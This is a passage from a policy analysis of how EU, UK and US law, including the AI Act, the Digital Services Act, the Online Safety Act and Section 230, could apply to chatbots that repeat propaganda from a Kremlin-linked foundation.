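According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, signatories of the code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In the code, harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what large numbers of people believe or do, for instance through deception or personal targeting. A propagandist using Claude to fill 70 fake news sites fits that description much better than a chatbot mistaking the Foundation for a charity. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that developers must also look for other systemic risks, including harm to democratic processes. A chatbot that regularly repeats hostile propaganda might pose such a risk.

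Some of the models in Demos's test are probably too small for these duties to apply. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Mistral Small 3.2 has 24 billion parameters, so it would reach 10²⁵ operations only after about 69 trillion tokens, more than any developer is known to have used for a model of that size. Leaving out small models is awkward because many companies build their chatbots on small, cheap ones. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

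The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed several of the act's dates, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| Duty | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission can fine developers of these models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
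| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Mark output as AI-generated, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The marking duty has limited relevance here, because a mark would show that a machine produced the answer but not that the claim came from the Foundation. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that providers must mark generated text, images and other output in machine-readable form, and that systems launched since 2 August 2026 had no extra time to comply.

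RSF's proposal to treat chatbots as high-risk could achieve more, because the act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. But Annex III covers particular uses, such as systems intended to influence elections, and OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT for that purpose. The EU would have to extend Annex III, and even then the duties would not start until December 2027. The act already bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but this would be hard to prove about a mistaken answer on power cuts.

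Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus has given a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models. The office could ask a developer how its assessment dealt with propaganda, but one false answer would not be enough to justify a fine.

### The Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act has no minimum number of users for its basic duties. It counts a service as a search engine if people can use it to search more than one website or database, and the regulator Ofcom confirmed in an open letter in November 2024 that this can include generative AI tools. A chatbot that searches the web for British users therefore very probably already has duties under the Act, even if it has far too few users for the EU's top tier.

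Since March 2025, search services have had to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content through them, and use proportionate systems to minimise that risk. The duties cover foreign interference, which Parliament made a priority offence, but not most falsehoods, which are legal. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The offence comes from the National Security Act 2023 and carries up to 14 years in prison. A prosecutor has to prove three things:

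1. The person did something the act prohibits, such as making a misrepresentation they knew to be false or misleading.
2. They acted for or on behalf of a foreign power, or intended to benefit one, in a way that met the act's conditions.
3. They intended to cause an "interference effect", such as manipulating how people take part in British politics, or were reckless about it.

The Foundation's articles might qualify, since it poses as a charity and may work for the Kremlin. But somebody would still have to connect a particular article with an effect in Britain, which is easier for a story about a British election than for one about cryptocurrency mining in Ukraine.

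Even if the Foundation's article is illegal, a chatbot's paraphrase of it may not be. A service has to treat content as illegal when it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including the state of mind. When a bot produces the content, the relevant state of mind under the act is that of whoever controls the bot. OpenAI or Mistral presumably does not want to interfere in British politics for Russia, so the answer itself is unlikely to amount to foreign interference. A link is different, because the act covers content that people encounter "in or via" search results. Ofcom would therefore have a better case over an answer that links to the Foundation than over one that does not disclose its source.

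In February 2026 Keir Starmer's government announced that it would bring all AI chatbots, including those that cannot search the web, under the illegal content duties. This would settle doubts about whether the duties cover companion apps, for example. It would do little about the Foundation's stories, because the duties would still apply only to criminal content. Demos's wider proposals for regulating language models would need a different law.

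### Section 230 and the lack of a general duty in the United States

American developers have often assumed that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects them. The 1996 law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else. It does not protect a company that is responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing the information.

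Under Section 230, a link to the Foundation or a passage copied from its page probably still counts as somebody else's information. A paraphrase is much less likely to count, because the model generates the wording. Justice Neil Gorsuch said during the 2023 Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* that AI can generate content beyond what the law protects. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, also think it does not cover generative AI. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

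Losing the immunity would not by itself make a false answer unlawful. Someone would still need a ground to sue, and no general federal duty requires a chatbot to be accurate or to screen out foreign propaganda. The main possible ground is defamation. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely connected him with embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. The First Amendment would also make it difficult to impose a broad new duty. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false.

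### One answer about cryptocurrency mining

Suppose ChatGPT searches the web and tells a user that officials close to Zelensky are mining cryptocurrency at state power stations and causing Ukraine's power cuts. The answer has no link and doesn't mention the Foundation. Several authorities might take an interest, depending on where the user lives.

| Who could act | Ground for acting against OpenAI | Prospects on this answer alone |
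|---|---|---|
| National sanctions authority in the EU | Asset freeze | Very poor |
| European Commission, from January 2027 | DSA duty to assess and reduce systemic risks | Poor, but useful as evidence of a pattern |
| EU AI Office | AI Act duty to assess risks from the most powerful models | Very poor |
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act duty to minimise illegal search content | Poor |
| An official whom the answer accuses | Defamation, or inaccurate personal data under EU law | Fair if the answer identifies them |
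| US Federal Trade Commission | Deceptive claims about the product | Very poor unless OpenAI promised better |

Private claims have the best chance of success because they concern what the answer said about the claimant. Public regulators mostly have to show that the company's systems were inadequate, and one answer is weak evidence of that. In September 2025 a Hamburg court granted a preliminary injunction against xAI over Grok's false statement that the campaign group Campact received tax money, treating the statement as xAI's own. EU data protection law also requires personal data to be accurate, and the Austrian privacy group noyb has used that rule in complaints about false information that ChatGPT made up.

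Whether anyone can sue depends heavily on the story, however. The phrase "officials close to Zelensky" may be too vague for any one official to sue over. The meat story accuses a country, so nobody could easily sue over it. Maia Sandu would have a much stronger case over the Foundation's claim that she sold children, because it names her. The law therefore does very little for users misled by the Foundation's stories, although it gives a remedy to people the Foundation defames.

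A European user can complain about a breach of the DSA to their national regulator, which can pass the complaint to the Irish regulator. But the user may not know that a story in ChatGPT's answer came from the Foundation. OpenAI's records could show which pages ChatGPT retrieved, and the Commission can demand that data. The Commission is therefore the authority best placed to discover the problem, if someone first gives it a reason to look.

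If Vibe gave the same answer, Mistral would not face the duties of a very large search engine unless the Commission designated it. If the answer came from a companion app built on a bare model, responsibility would be split further. The app's maker would be responsible for the product, while the model's developer might have duties only under the AI Act.

### The case against stricter rules

Developers facing large fines would probably avoid many false claims, but they might also avoid many true ones. A cautious company could refuse all questions about corruption in Ukraine, and users would then lose accurate reporting on the Energoatom scandal along with the invented mining story. The DSA partly guards against this by requiring companies to assess damage to freedom of expression as a systemic risk. But regulators can see a false answer more easily than one a company never gave, so companies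 will tend to face more pressure over false answers than over refusals.

A strict duty of accuracy would be unworkable. If ChatGPT's EU search users each asked ten questions a month and it answered 99.9% of them correctly, they would still get about 1.6 million wrong answers a month. Some questions, particularly about a war, have no settled answer when people ask them. A rule that penalised wrong answers would have to specify what information ChatGPT should have had, and by what date.

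A duty to measure and reduce such errors would avoid much of this, and it is close to what the DSA already requires of ChatGPT. It would not give every misled user a remedy, but no official would have to decide whether each answer is true.

Lists of permitted sources are more dangerous than exclusion lists, because they exclude by default any site that nobody has approved. RSF's *Russia* describes how the Russian authorities use official blacklists of "foreign agents" and "undesirable organisations" as tools of censorship, and counts nearly 300 media outlets on the foreign agents list. Those lists punish outlets for independence. A European list would presumably have honest aims, but a later government could use it for other purposes.

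DFRLab reports that in Ukraine, civil society groups publish "White Lists" of reliable outlets, while government bodies keep lists of media with clear ties to the Kremlin. This seems better than letting a ministry approve the press, since readers can ignore a private recommendation. Chatbot users would find it harder to ignore if the developer built it into the search without telling them. RSF's own certification scheme for news organisations, the Journalism Trust Initiative, could raise the same problem if every developer adopted it.

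None of the laws described here requires a list of approved sources, but one could emerge informally if regulators began to accept a particular list as proof that a company had reduced its risks. Companies would then have a strong incentive to use that list, even though no legislature had voted for it.

A Verfassungsblog article supports designation but raises the concern that the Commission is both a political body and the sole enforcer. The United States has treated European enforcement as discrimination against its companies and has banned some people involved in it from entering the country, including the former commissioner Thierry Breton. The Commission might be lenient with OpenAI to avoid a trade dispute, or it might be accused of treating the company harshly to win one. The same article cites estimates of $150 million and €260 million for what compliance costs a single large platform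 each year. OpenAI can afford that, but a European competitor approaching 45 million users might find it a serious burden.

### Official follow-up to December 2026

Between October and early December 2026, no enforcement action, official inquiry or parliamentary question appears to have named the Foundation or the Demos report in connection with chatbots. Regulators do not announce every letter they send, so some may have raised the matter privately.

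Ofcom and the Commission have acted on other chatbot harms. In January 2026 both opened investigations into X after Grok produced sexualised images of real people. Those images had identifiable victims and were easier to recognise as a legal problem than a false story about power stations.

France may be the member state most likely to press the issue. According to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update 03/03/2026* (2026), France's 2026–2030 strategy against foreign digital interference combines DSA enforcement with oversight of AI risks and strengthens the role of VIGINUM, the unit that traced the Foundation's part in Storm-1516. The strategy predates Demos's findings.

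OpenAI's first risk assessment for ChatGPT is due in January 2027, but the DSA lets a company publish its assessment up to three months after receiving its annual audit report. If the first audit takes a full year, the public may not know until spring 2028 whether the assessment mentions sources like the Foundation.
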